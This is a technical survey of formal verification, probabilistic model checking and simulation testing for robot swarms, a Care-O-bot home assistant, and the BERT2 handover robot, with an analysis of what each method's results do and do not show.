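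In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked this algorithm with NuSMV, a model checker without probabilities. They placed two or three robots on a square grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. They checked whether every robot satisfies □◇connected, which means that a robot may lose contact but must always regain it later.

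The result depended on how the model scheduled the robots' moves. When they moved one at a time, the property failed in every case, even with two robots. Dixon and colleagues attribute these failures to the model, in which a robot could lose contact and then have to wait while another moved further away. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so the researchers judged simultaneous movement more realistic. They reached this view after seeing the other versions fail, but the reason they give does not depend on those results.

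With simultaneous movement, the property held for two robots and failed for three. In one counterexample, two robots travel north together while the third goes south and loses contact. The third robot turns round and follows them, but all three move at the same speed, so it always stays two squares behind, one square out of range. The leading pair never turn back, because each still has a neighbour. Doubling the radio range or raising α from 1 to 2 did not prevent failures.

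This was a known flaw. A robot or group linked to the rest of the swarm by a single connection can break away. A later algorithm, beta, addresses the problem. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a simulator and proved that a certain kind of counterexample on a small grid also occurs on every larger grid. The check did not measure how often a real swarm would split.

The model checking also could not cover a realistic number of robots, since simulations of the algorithm typically use about 40. On a 5 by 5 grid, each robot has 200 combinations of position, direction and mode, so three robots have 8 million and a fourth would bring the total to 1.6 billion. Some of the three-robot checks took several hours. The property would also need strengthening for four or more robots, because two separate pairs could satisfy it.

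*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes Winfield and Julien Nembrini's finding that a partly broken robot can do more harm to a swarm than one that has failed completely. A robot whose wheels had failed but whose radio still worked held the whole swarm in place. A model that counted only searching and resting robots could not represent this fault.

### Results for swarms of any size

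A result for three robots may not hold for thirty. With parameterised verification, researchers try to prove a property for every number of robots at once. No procedure can answer every question of this kind, so they restrict the systems they consider or accept that some checks will be inconclusive.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, model only as many individual robots as the property mentions. A single abstract agent stands for all the others, and its state records which states at least one of them is in. When one of these other robots finds food, it may have been the last one searching, or others may still be searching. The abstract model allows both outcomes, so it over-approximates swarms of every size.

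If a property holds in this model, it holds for every larger swarm. A failure may be a false alarm, caused for example by an endless stream of robots leaving a state that none ever enters.

The method requires all the robots to run the same finite program. They can act alone, interact one at a time with their shared environment, or all act together, but two robots cannot exchange a private message directly. The property being checked must concern a fixed number of robots and cannot refer to "the next step".

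Some behaviour appears only when a swarm is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore look for a threshold size above which every swarm has a given property. Their procedure finds such a threshold whenever one exists, though not necessarily the smallest. It applies to identical robots that move simultaneously in a finite arena, and they demonstrate it on the beta algorithm.

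Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extend the approach to robots with random behaviour. If the highest probability of an event in the abstract model is at most x, it is also at most x in every larger swarm. In their foraging example, the chance that the nest receives any food in fewer than eight steps is at most 75 per cent, however many robots there are. The chance stays this low even in a huge swarm because the model lets robots act one at a time, so a step is a single action by one robot.

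Another of their examples shows that adding robots can make a swarm less reliable. Robots move along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have sensors, which can be wrong by up to two units. When one of these sensors first reads 20 or more, its robot signals the robots without sensors to stop. Each extra sensor adds a chance of a premature signal. The calculated probability that a robot without a sensor stops outside the target range rises with the number of sensors, and its upper limit in the abstract model is 1.

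### Probabilities for a single agent

Randomness also matters for single machines. Webster and colleagues used a PRISM model to check an unmanned aircraft with a 95 per cent accurate sensor, and found 87 per cent compliance with the head-on rule. They changed one instruction so that the aircraft took avoiding action with probability 0.95 and continued normally with probability 0.05. With a perfect sensor, the same model satisfied the rule with probability 1. They modelled missed aircraft but not false alarms.

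PRISM checked each rule in milliseconds, but the researchers had to write the model by hand and found PRISM's low-level language awkward for more complex decisions.

LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent) avoids the hand translation by using a script to convert the whole agent program into a PRISM model. The programmer writes the probabilities of sensor readings and action outcomes into the program. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) based LISA on a version of the BDI language AgentSpeak, simplified to reduce the number of states. LISA treats goals as a kind of belief and handles all new events in each reasoning cycle instead of choosing one.

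Izzo and colleagues proved that the model can be a Markov chain if every plan has a different triggering condition. If two plans share one, the agent has to choose between them, and the model becomes an MDP. These proofs concern the design of the language, so users still have to trust the script.

Their example is a boat that searches an area of sea for mines. When it discovers that it has missed a spot, it can go back immediately or wait until the end of the mission. They asked for the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps:

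Pmin=? [F≤100 mission_complete = 1]

| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | 63.6% |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 63.9% |

Because checking is fast once PRISM has built the model, Izzo and colleagues propose that the agent also run checks during a mission. When several plans apply, the agent could calculate each plan's probability of success and choose the one most likely to succeed. A mistaken probability would then affect the boat's behaviour as well as its verification.

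### Estimating probabilities by sampling

Some models are too large for exact calculation. Statistical model checking instead runs a simulation many times, checks the property on each run, and uses the proportion of runs that satisfy it to estimate its probability. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) propose methods of this kind for swarms in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*.

A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of independent runs. For an estimate within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being further away, the number is

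n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Being 95 per cent confident that the error is no greater than one percentage point (δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01) requires 18,445 runs. This number is the same for three robots or three thousand, although each run takes longer with more robots. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs.

Sampling is much less practical for rare events. Webster and colleagues cite a certification requirement that a single fault with catastrophic consequences must not occur more than once in 10⁹ flying hours. Supporting that limit with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion independent simulated hours, even if no such fault appeared. Sampling also requires a probability for every choice, so someone must first decide how to settle the open choices in an MDP. An exact checker can check all the ways of settling them.

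### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these results depend on the probabilities in the model. Sensitivity analysis tests how much by repeating the calculation with different values, as Konur and colleagues did when they varied the food supply and swarm size. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) reports about 55 properties checked with PRISM and uses repeated checks to plot the probabilities that robots are searching, picking up items or dropping them off.

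In the four-state example, the probability of delivering an item before resting changes as follows:

| Chance of finding an item per step | Chance of starting to rest per step | Delivery before rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 84% |

Varying only the chance of finding an item gives a range of 47 to 73 per cent. Varying both values widens the range to 38 to 84 per cent, so an analyst who changes one value at a time can underestimate the uncertainty.

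An interval model includes the ranges from the start by giving each step a lowest and highest possible probability. The checker then calculates the best and worst results within these limits, which can come from experiments. If a robot found an item on 200 of 1,000 search steps, a 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. With the chance of resting fixed at 0.1, the probability of delivery before rest would then lie between about 61 and 67 per cent.

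Wider intervals do not necessarily correct a model with the wrong structure. The four-state model gives the robot the same chance of finding an item on every search step, but a real robot that has found nothing for several minutes is probably in an empty part of the arena. Its chance on the next step is therefore lower than the average from the experiment. Representing this would require more states, for the robot's location or how long it has searched.

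## A robot assistant in the home: verifying interaction and teamwork with people

A robot that helps someone at home depends on that person, who may ignore its questions or ask for something while it is busy. Researchers at Liverpool and Hertfordshire studied this kind of interaction with the Care-O-bot, a commercially available robot that its manufacturer, Fraunhofer IPA, modelled on a butler. It has an arm, a tray, coloured lights, a screen and a synthetic voice. In the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a furnished three-bedroom house near Hatfield, more than 50 sensors detect such things as whether the fridge door is open or someone is sitting on the sofa.

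### Rules and priorities

The Care-O-bot chooses what to do from a database of behaviours, 31 by default. Each has preconditions and a list of actions, much like the guard and body of a Gwendolen plan. Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, use the fridge alert as their main example. It can start once the fridge sensor has been on for more than 30 seconds, provided the robot has not already alerted the resident. The robot then does the following:

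1. It turns its lights yellow and drives to the living room.
2. It turns its lights white and announces that the fridge door is open.
3. It cancels any pending trips to the charger, table or sofa.
4. It offers a choice on its screen between going to the kitchen and waiting where it is.
5. It records that it has alerted the resident.

The robot performs one behaviour at a time. If the preconditions of several hold at once, it runs the highest-priority one. Some behaviours always run to completion, while others stop if a higher-priority behaviour becomes possible.

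| Behaviour | Priority | Can be interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Check the doorbell | 80 | No |
| Answer the door | 70 | No |
| Fridge alert | 60 | No |
| Five o'clock medicine | 50 | Yes |
| Go to the kitchen | 40 | Yes |
| Suggest watching television | 30 | Yes |

With these settings, an open fridge can interrupt the medicine behaviour.

### Checking the rules with NuSMV

Dixon and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand for the model checker NuSMV. One variable records the selected behaviour and another records the robot's progress through it. The model tests the preconditions in order of priority, so the first that holds determines the next behaviour. Sensor values can change arbitrarily at any step, so the doorbell may ring while the fridge is open and the television is on. To keep the model small, the researchers left out delays of up to a minute and measured longer periods in steps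 of 15 minutes.

The model had 130,593 reachable states. The researchers checked seven properties:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the resident has not been alerted, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then announces it | Fails | 11.1 s |
| The same, if the robot has already selected the fridge alert | Holds | 12.3 s |
| If the resident chooses "go to kitchen", the robot eventually gets there | Fails | 7.7 s |
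| The same, if the robot eventually selects that behaviour | Fails | 9.3 s |
| If someone has been on the sofa with the television on and the other conditions hold, the robot eventually comes over and suggests watching together | Fails | 11.6 s |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | Holds | 6.4 s |
| If a fridge alert becomes possible during a trip to the kitchen, the trip stops at the next step, unless the tray is moving | Holds | 6.9 s |

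Dixon and colleagues had predicted all four failures from the priorities and interruptions. Some may be harmless. If someone closes the fridge while the robot is answering the door, the robot has no reason to give the alert, but the first property still fails. A better requirement would apply only if the fridge door stays open and no higher-priority behaviour keeps the robot busy.

The failed kitchen request matters more to a resident, who has chosen an option on the screen and may reasonably expect the robot to carry it out. Cancelled trips could cause similar trouble. If a fridge alert interrupts a robot on its way to the sofa, the robot may never resume the trip.

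### Brahms: people and robots in one model

The NuSMV model contains sensors but no person. Another study used Brahms, a language Maarten Sierhuis devised for simulating how people work. NASA Ames developed it further, and NASA has used it to model teams of astronauts and robots. Brahms represents people, robots and software as agents whose beliefs may differ from the facts.

An agent has two kinds of rule, thoughtframes and workframes. A thoughtframe updates the agent's beliefs instantly. For example, if the agent believes it is raining, a thoughtframe can add the belief that it needs an umbrella. A workframe contains activities that take time, such as walking to the shops. It can detect facts in the agent's surroundings and stop or continue accordingly. A shared clock jumps to the time when the next activity finishes. If three agents have 10, 30 and 45 minutes of work left, the clock moves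 forward 10 minutes. The first agent then chooses a new activity, and the others have 20 and 35 minutes left.

Brahms had no formal definition of how its programs run, so a model checker had no precise description of their behaviour to check. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues supplied this definition in *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*. It represents an agent's situation by nine items, including its beliefs, current workframe and internal time. Rules specify how these items change as the agent processes its thoughtframes, checks for new facts and then carries out its workframes.

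Stocker and colleagues then built a translator that converts a Brahms model into PROMELA for SPIN, the model checker used on the Remote Agent. They could not prove the translation correct because Brahms is proprietary and they had no access to its source code, so they compared SPIN's simulations with those of Brahms. *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013) reports that when a rule applies to any one of several agents, Brahms chooses one at random, but the translation always takes the first it finds. SPIN may therefore miss an error that occurs only when Brahms chooses another agent.

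### The same request, with the opposite result

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, used this translator to check the Care-O-bot. One of their four properties covers the same kitchen request that failed in NuSMV:

□ (B(robot, B(person, go_to_kitchen)) → ◇ B(robot, in_kitchen))

One property is that if the robot believes the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is there. The formula for this property nests one agent's belief inside another's, which AJPF's property language does not allow, so the translator stores the robot's version of the person's belief separately from the person's own.

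SPIN verified this property and the other three. The result differs from NuSMV's mainly because the Brahms model allowed fewer other events in the house. In the first version of the Brahms study, the doorbell never rang, and the person's actions could trigger only one behaviour at a time. That version also left out the robot's priorities and interruptions. In the published listings, the fridge alert and the television suggestion both have priority 10, although the real robot gives them 60 and 30. The Brahms result therefore shows that the property holds when the robot has nothing else to respond to, but it may fail when other events need a response, as the NuSMV result shows.

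The property about medicine is also too weak for its purpose. It only requires the robot to believe, at some point after 5 pm, that the medicine is due, so a robot that held this belief but never mentioned the medicine would satisfy the property.

### When the robot waits for a reply

After a fridge alert, the robot asks the resident a question, and its next action depends on the answer. Dixon shows the Brahms code for this exchange in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*. In one workframe, the robot announces the alert, asks the question and records that it has asked. If the resident chooses the kitchen, a second workframe sends the robot there and clears the record.

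It would be wrong to require that the robot always goes to the kitchen after asking, because the person may prefer it to wait. The formula about the kitchen request makes the robot's obligation depend on the reply. It still leaves out the case in which the person does not answer. The alert can run only if no question is outstanding, and in the published part of the code only a reply clears the record. A resident who ignores the screen might therefore prevent the robot from giving another alert. This property would expose the problem:

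□ (question_outstanding → ◇ ¬question_outstanding)

This property fails if the person can stay silent forever, unless the programmer adds a time limit after which the robot drops the question. A model in which the person always answers would not reveal this fault. In Webster and colleagues' first model, the person always agreed when the robot suggested watching television, so the check did not cover refusal or silence.

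The alert does not make the robot close the fridge, so closing it depends on both the robot and the resident. If the robot always tells the resident about an open door, and the resident always closes the door after hearing about it, then the door eventually closes. SPIN or NuSMV can check whether the robot always tells the resident, but the resident's response is an assumption.

In Stocker's home-care example, Bob, who has dementia, lives with a helper robot and an "intelligent" house. The robot puts Bob's medicine on a tray, checks every hour whether he has taken it and reminds him if he has not. After two reminders it notifies the house, which calls a care worker. SPIN verified that the care worker arrives within two hours of the call, but only if the worker's other duties take less than two hours. This limit excludes the time taken by the hourly reminders, so the requirement could be met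 even if Bob received his medicine roughly four hours late.

Stocker also wanted the house to find out whenever Bob misses his medicine. The printed formula is

◇ (not_taken → house_believes_not_taken)

This is true if Bob has taken his medicine at some moment, even if he later misses a dose and the house never detects it. The intended requirement is □(not_taken → ◇ house_believes_not_taken).

In a second example, set in a hospital, an error in the simulated patients' behaviour caused a violation. A robot took away a water jug to refill it, but the patient kept drinking from the missing jug. When the robot returned the jug, the patient's outdated belief overwrote the fact that it was full, so it counted as nearly empty again. Stocker corrected this error and a second modelling error, and SPIN then verified the property.

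### A person has no program to check

AJPF can run a robot's own decision-making program, but Bob and the care worker have no such program. Whoever verifies the system has to write one for them, and the verification result depends on how well that program represents what people do. Researchers have tried several ways to model this behaviour.

The simplest is to let the person choose freely from a list of actions. With a complete list, the model over-approximates the person's behaviour. Webster and colleagues began with six options for each hour between noon and 9 pm, including doing nothing. They then used sensor records from one person who lived in the Robot House for about four and a half days to build three further models. All four properties held in every model. The figures below are for the kitchen request:

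| Model of the person | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six options chosen by the researchers | 302,160 | 9.9 s |
| Exact replay of 21 hours of the record | 114,501 | 8.4 s |
| 26 activities, mostly from the record | 1,122,836 | 107 s |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4,470,619 | 872 s |

The last model allows activities to overlap, such as having a meal and taking medicine. This is more realistic, but the combinations still come from one person's few days in the house. Software inferred the activities from the sensors, for example by treating someone in bed as asleep if the bedroom lamp had been off for at least five seconds. The models also assume that all sensors are accurate. Webster and colleagues reasonably argue that checking several models of human behaviour gives greater confidence than checking one, but all four share these assumptions about the sensors.

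A second approach starts with the steps a person is supposed to follow and adds mistakes. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and Radu Siminiceanu developed a method that automatically adds omissions, repetitions and misplaced actions to a task model, up to a limit set by the analyst. They applied it to the operation of a radiation therapy machine. A successful check shows that the system tolerates any combination of these mistakes within the limit. The analyst can find the correct steps by studying the task but has to use judgement to set the limit. A ten-step task has 10 possible versions with one step omitted and another 45 with two omitted. The method suits a nurse following a procedure better than a resident at home, who often has no correct sequence to follow.

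A probabilistic model needs data about the people concerned, and an average response rate may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob responds to 70 per cent of reminders. If his responses are independent, he will ignore two in a row 9 per cent of the time. If he instead responds to 95 per cent on good days and 45 per cent on bad days, and good and bad days are equally common, his average is still 70 per cent, but he will ignore two in a row on the same day about 15 per cent of the time.

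Livia Lestingi, Mehrnoosh Askarpour and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano added fatigue to models of robots that guide or follow people in hospitals. A person's fatigue F runs from 0 to 1. If it starts at F₀, then after walking for time t it is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

and it falls again during rest. The rate λ differs between people, and the values come from ergonomics research. A random element also allows people to depart from what the robot expects. Statistical model checking estimates the probability that the robot completes its task, so designers can compare, for instance, a short route with a longer one that includes a rest. With an invented rate of 0.1 per minute, a rested person reaches a fatigue level of 0.6 after about nine minutes. If the true rate is twice as high, this takes less than five minutes. A hospital would therefore need to know whether the published rates suit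 its own patients.

People with a fixed job are easier to model. In *Formal verification of astronaut-rover teams for planetary surface operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used Brahms and SPIN to verify a team in which a rover has to respond to an astronaut working outside, with the astronaut's predicted behaviour modelled as an agent. Such predictions are more plausible for a planned mission than for everyday life at home, although an astronaut can also depart from the plan.

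Another option is to monitor the person's position while the robot is running. Farrell and colleagues describe an example from a simulated warehouse competition, in which ROSMonitoring checks the distance between a human operator and a robot hanging from an overhead track. The distance limits come from standards for robots that work alongside people. This monitor checks only distance, so it cannot show whether the person and the robot will finish their work.

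### Rules that residents write

The Robot House also has an interface, Teach-me, that lets residents create behaviours by combining sensors, times and robot actions. Participants in a user evaluation generally found this kind of personalisation useful and easy to use. However, a new behaviour may interfere with an existing one, and a resident is unlikely to notice this by reading the database.

Dixon gives the example of two rules for 2 pm, one reminding the resident about a favourite television programme and the other about medicine. User-written behaviours all have priority 0, and the robot chooses between equal priorities by the order in which it loaded them, which is random. If it loads the television rule first and 2 pm has passed by the time it finishes that reminder, the medicine reminder may never run, even though each rule is correct by itself.

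Checking new rules quickly requires automatic translation. In *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, Gainer developed CRutoN, a tool that converts the database into input for NuSMV. For the original behaviours, its model gave the same seven results as the handwritten one, and the tool needed the user's help only once. By default, CRutoN leaves out the random choice between behaviours of equal priority, because no two behaviours in the original database always became possible together. The two reminders at 2 pm always do, so checking them would require the option Gainer added to include the random choice.

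Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, built checks into the teaching system. The checks distinguish behaviours that will never run from those that might not. Suppose a new rule has precondition *g*, and *h* is true when some higher-priority behaviour can run. If *h* is true whenever *g* is, the new rule can never start. If the two are only sometimes true together, the rule may be delayed or not run at all. Because user-written rules have the lowest priority, a visitor at the door could delay almost any of them, so warning about every possible delay would be of little use. The system has to present the conflicts that matter in a way residents can understand.

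### Verified behaviour that people dislike or misunderstand

A robot can satisfy every verified property and still annoy or confuse the person it is helping. The fridge alert interrupts whatever the resident is doing, and none of the seven NuSMV properties limits how often it may do so. Designers could add such a limit, but they would need to ask residents what it should be.

A resident's misunderstanding of the robot is harder to express as a formal property. The robot shows a yellow light when it is moving and a white light when it has stopped. Its rules include short waits so that the light does not turn white too early. If the model included these waits, a model checker could confirm that the light turns white only after the robot stops, but only a study with people can establish whether residents know what the colours mean.

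People may also trust a robot more or less than its behaviour justifies. In an experiment that Dixon describes, 40 participants met another robot, Sunflower, in the Robot House. For some, it moved erratically and played the wrong music. The robot then asked participants to do odd things while setting the table, such as throwing away the householder's letters, pouring juice into a plant and logging in to the householder's laptop. The faults affected how reliable and trustworthy the robot seemed, but did not appear to affect whether people followed its instructions. That depended more on the request, particularly whether its effects could be undone.

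The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people will stop obeying a robot once it is obviously faulty. A designer who relied on residents to refuse bad instructions would need evidence that they do. It would be safer to check that the robot never gives an instruction with harmful and irreversible effects, which is a property of its own rules. The experiment did not compare verified robots with unverified ones, so it cannot show whether verification makes people's trust more accurate.

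## A robot that hands over table legs: simulation testing guided by coverage

The checks on the Care-O-bot covered its rules but not its movements. Movement matters more for BERT2, a humanoid torso with two arms at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, because it has to put objects into people's hands. BERT2 helps a person assemble a table by handing over one leg at a time. When the person asks for a leg, the robot picks one up, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person says they are ready too, and the robot then checks whether their head is turned towards the leg (gaze), their hand is on it (location) and they are pulling on it (pressure). It should let go only if all three are true.

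About 200 lines of Python control these decisions, and a model checker could search a model of that code. But a handover can also fail because the grip slips, the arm moves too fast or another program responds late, so Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues ran the robot's real code in a physics simulator (*Coverage-Driven Verification*, 2015). They chose their tests with a method from chip design, where engineers also have to check many components working at the same time.

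### Four components and a feedback loop

Coverage-driven verification uses a testbench with four components:

1. The test generator produces a sequence of actions for a simulated person, such as "ask for a leg, wait, look at the leg". It then picks exact values for each action, such as the position and angle of the head.
2. The driver carries out the sequence in the simulator, where the person consists of a floating head and hand. Their movements change the simulated sensor readings, which reach the robot's code through its usual inputs.
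3. The checker is a set of runtime monitors, called assertions, with at least one for each requirement. For example, whenever the code closes the gripper, a monitor reports a failure if the person's hand is within 5 centimetres of the robot's.
4. The coverage collector records what the tests have exercised.

Engineers then look for gaps in the coverage and add tests that target them. The Bristol researchers measured coverage in three ways. Code coverage is the share of the program's statements that have run. Assertion coverage records which monitors the tests have triggered, since a monitor that is never triggered checks nothing. Situation coverage records which combinations of human and robot behaviour have occurred.

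### Random, constrained and model-based tests

The simplest generator strings the person's actions together at random. A constrained generator fixes some of them, in this case the opening steps that activate the robot. For model-based tests, the researchers described the robot, the person and the sensors as timed automata in Uppaal, the model checker used for the vehicle platoon. They then asked whether a situation was reachable:

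E◇ (gaze_ok ∧ pressure_ok ∧ location_ok ∧ released)

E◇ means "some run eventually reaches". Uppaal returns an example of such a run, and the person's part of it becomes a test. The formula is suitable for generating tests, but a verdict of "true" shows only that a correct handover is possible. This is much weaker than the requirement that the robot always releases the leg when the readings are right.

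The table gives the number of tests that triggered the monitors for four of the five requirements.

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all three readings are right | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Do not release it if any reading is wrong | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within a time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| Do not close the gripper near the person's hand | 46 | 93 | 4 |

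No monitor reported a failure, but the 200 random and constrained tests never reached the instructions for releasing the object, because a random sequence rarely contains all the right actions in the right order. Random tests also produced a case the researchers had not planned for, in which the person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before a monitor could finish its check.

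A follow-up study, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), added requirements about speed. The robot started too fast in all 204 tests. In one of the four model-based tests, its hand hit the person at more than the permitted 250 millimetres per second. The researchers later added speed limits to the software that plans the arm's movements.

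The same study shows how the feedback loop works. The researchers listed 11 things the person might do and three possible outcomes: the robot releases the object, keeps hold of it or runs out of time. Of the 33 combinations, correct code should reach only 20. The first 100 tests, which were random, reached 7 of these, and 160 model-based tests raised the total to 15. The five still missing all involved the robot running out of time, so the researchers shortened the time limits and ran 180 more tests, which reached all five. None of the 440 tests reached a forbidden combination.

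### BDI agents that play the person

BDI programs can also be used to test a robot that has no BDI program of its own. In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), one agent plays the person and another represents the robot's code. A controlling agent starts the interaction by giving the person a belief. In simplified notation, one of the person's plans is:

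`+!activate : {leg2} ← send(robot_code, leg)`

Under this plan, a person who has the belief `leg2` asks the robot for a leg, and the request triggers one of the robot agent's plans. The software records the resulting sequence and turns the person's part into a test.

The controlling agent can choose from 38 beliefs, which gives 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, possible sets. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compared choosing the sets by hand, at random and by reinforcement learning that rewarded exercising more of the agents' plans. The learning took about three hours, and all three methods reached the same maximum code coverage. But the monitor for releasing a leg ran in 91 of the 138 hand-chosen tests and only 24 of the 134 learned ones, so rewarding plan coverage did not ensure that tests would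 often check this requirement.

In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) then compared 160 random tests, 160 tests from timed automata and 160 from BDI agents. They sorted the possible situations into 14 groups.

| | Random | Timed automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of situations reached | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Failures to decide in time after sensing | 4 | 50 | 16 |
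| Failures to release a leg when the readings were right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Failures of the rule for when the readings were wrong | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gripper closed near the person's hand | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Time to build the model | None needed | 10.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Lines in the model | None needed | 725 | 348 |

The BDI tests reached 92 per cent of the code, the highest coverage possible in this setting. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that BDI agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only the BDI tests produced violations of the rule for wrong readings. The evidence is thin because it rests on two failures. The BDI tests checked that rule 65 times and the automata tests 97 times. If each check had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have fallen among the BDI tests about 16 per cent of the time.

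Random tests also revealed the gripper hazard, a fault that could crush someone's fingers, far more often than the other tests did, even though they would rank last by coverage. The reason is probably that a simulated person who ignores the procedure puts a hand where a cooperative person would not.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a home-care robot that shares a flat with a small dog, using 50 tests from each method. All three methods exposed the main fault, which was that the robot sometimes collided with the dog, fell over and could not continue.

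### One handover, three methods

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked the same requirements with a formal model, a simulator and physical experiments. Whenever the results disagreed, they looked for the cause and corrected whatever was wrong. They call this approach corroborative verification and validation.

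The researchers began by requiring that at least 95 per cent of handovers succeed for a factory, and at least 60 per cent for a research prototype. They wrote the formal model by hand for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. In the experiment, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers, after practising until they had succeeded three times in a row.

| Evidence, in the order they obtained it | Successful handovers |
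|---|---|
| PRISM, assuming each sensor is 95 per cent accurate | 99.999% |
| 100 simulations | 80% |
| 100 handovers with volunteers | 88% |
| 500 simulations with a corrected simulator | 87.8% |
| PRISM with a corrected model | 88.0% |

The simulations fell short of PRISM's first result because the object sometimes slipped out of the gripper, a possibility the formal model had left out. The monitor for this requirement was also wrong, because it started only once the sensor readings were right and so missed any object the robot had already dropped. The researchers changed it to start when the robot grasps the object.

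The simulator, however, exaggerated how often the robot's grip failed. When the real robot picked up and carried the object 100 times, its grip failed three times, compared with 20 in the simulations. In the volunteers' trials that followed, the pressure sensor missed a gentle pull in seven handovers, and the motion-tracking system lost the object in three. The simulator had reproduced neither kind of failure. The researchers then corrected it by replacing its default values for properties such as mass and material with more realistic ones, adding tracking errors and lowering the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1.

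Putting the measured sensor errors into PRISM barely changed its result. In the model, each sensor could keep taking new readings until the robot timed out after 100 seconds, so one wrong reading rarely mattered. But the researchers had measured errors per handover, and someone who pulls too gently may do so throughout. When they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the result fell to 90.0 per cent. Adding grip failures reduced it to 88.2 per cent.

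The last correction came from a crash in one of the 500 new simulations. The program that plans the arm's movements had not responded in time, and the robot's code had no instructions for that situation. Including this failure brought PRISM's result to 88.0 per cent.

Webster and colleagues argue that the agreement between the three methods makes the success rate more trustworthy. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they had adjusted both models to match the volunteers' trials. PRISM's final answer is simply the product of four success rates, for pressure sensing, location sensing, grip and software:

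0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the trials. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 80 to 93 per cent, so a match to within 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence of the true rate. The interval is still narrow enough to show that the robot meets the research target and misses the factory one. The comparison was more useful for showing what each model had left out.

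Webster and colleagues did not repeat this process for the remaining requirements, and some of the disagreements are informative:

- **The robot hands over the object if the person is ready.** This held in all 446 simulations that checked it but in only 88 of 98 real handovers. The simulation's monitor counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so it could not detect a sensor error.
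- **The robot does not hand over the object if the person is not ready.** The volunteers were always ready, so only the simulations and PRISM checked this.
- **The robot's hand moves slowly within 10 centimetres of the person.** The simulated person never came that close. The robot passed all 90 checks in the laboratory.
- **The robot starts at restricted speed.** It broke this rule in 20 of 98 real trials and 63 of 500 simulations. PRISM could not check it because the model contained no speeds.

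The researchers recommend limiting the robot's speed when it resets and adding ways to recover from faults such as the crash. They do not report making these changes.

### How many successful tests are enough?

The crash shows that testing can find errors that proof misses, because it involved the real code and a delay in another program, and the formal model included neither. Simulation can also reveal physical effects such as a slipping grip, just as the flight simulator revealed how gradual turns affected the unmanned aircraft's separation. Testing cannot show that no errors remain, but under certain assumptions it can support a limit on how often failures occur.

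Suppose each test fails with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Each BERT2 simulation took about 69 seconds, which gives these times on one computer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Successful tests needed | Simulation time |
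|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.4 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 6.6 years |

A short run of successes is weak evidence that a component is reliable. The gaze sensor made no errors in 98 handovers, so the researchers set its error rate to zero in PRISM. A true error rate of 3 per cent would also fit that record, and lower the predicted success rate from 88 to about 85 per cent. If the software crashes once in 500 handovers, 100 trials have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

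The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that the software stays the same. Coverage-driven tests deliberately break the second assumption by including rare situations far more often than they occur in real use. These tests are good for finding faults, but their failure rate is not the rate users would experience.

Independence can also fail when the same person does several handovers. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of practice or robotics experience on the volunteers' results, but two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the twelve failures. If people differ in how they pull or where they put their hands, ten handovers by one person provide less information than one handover by each of ten people.

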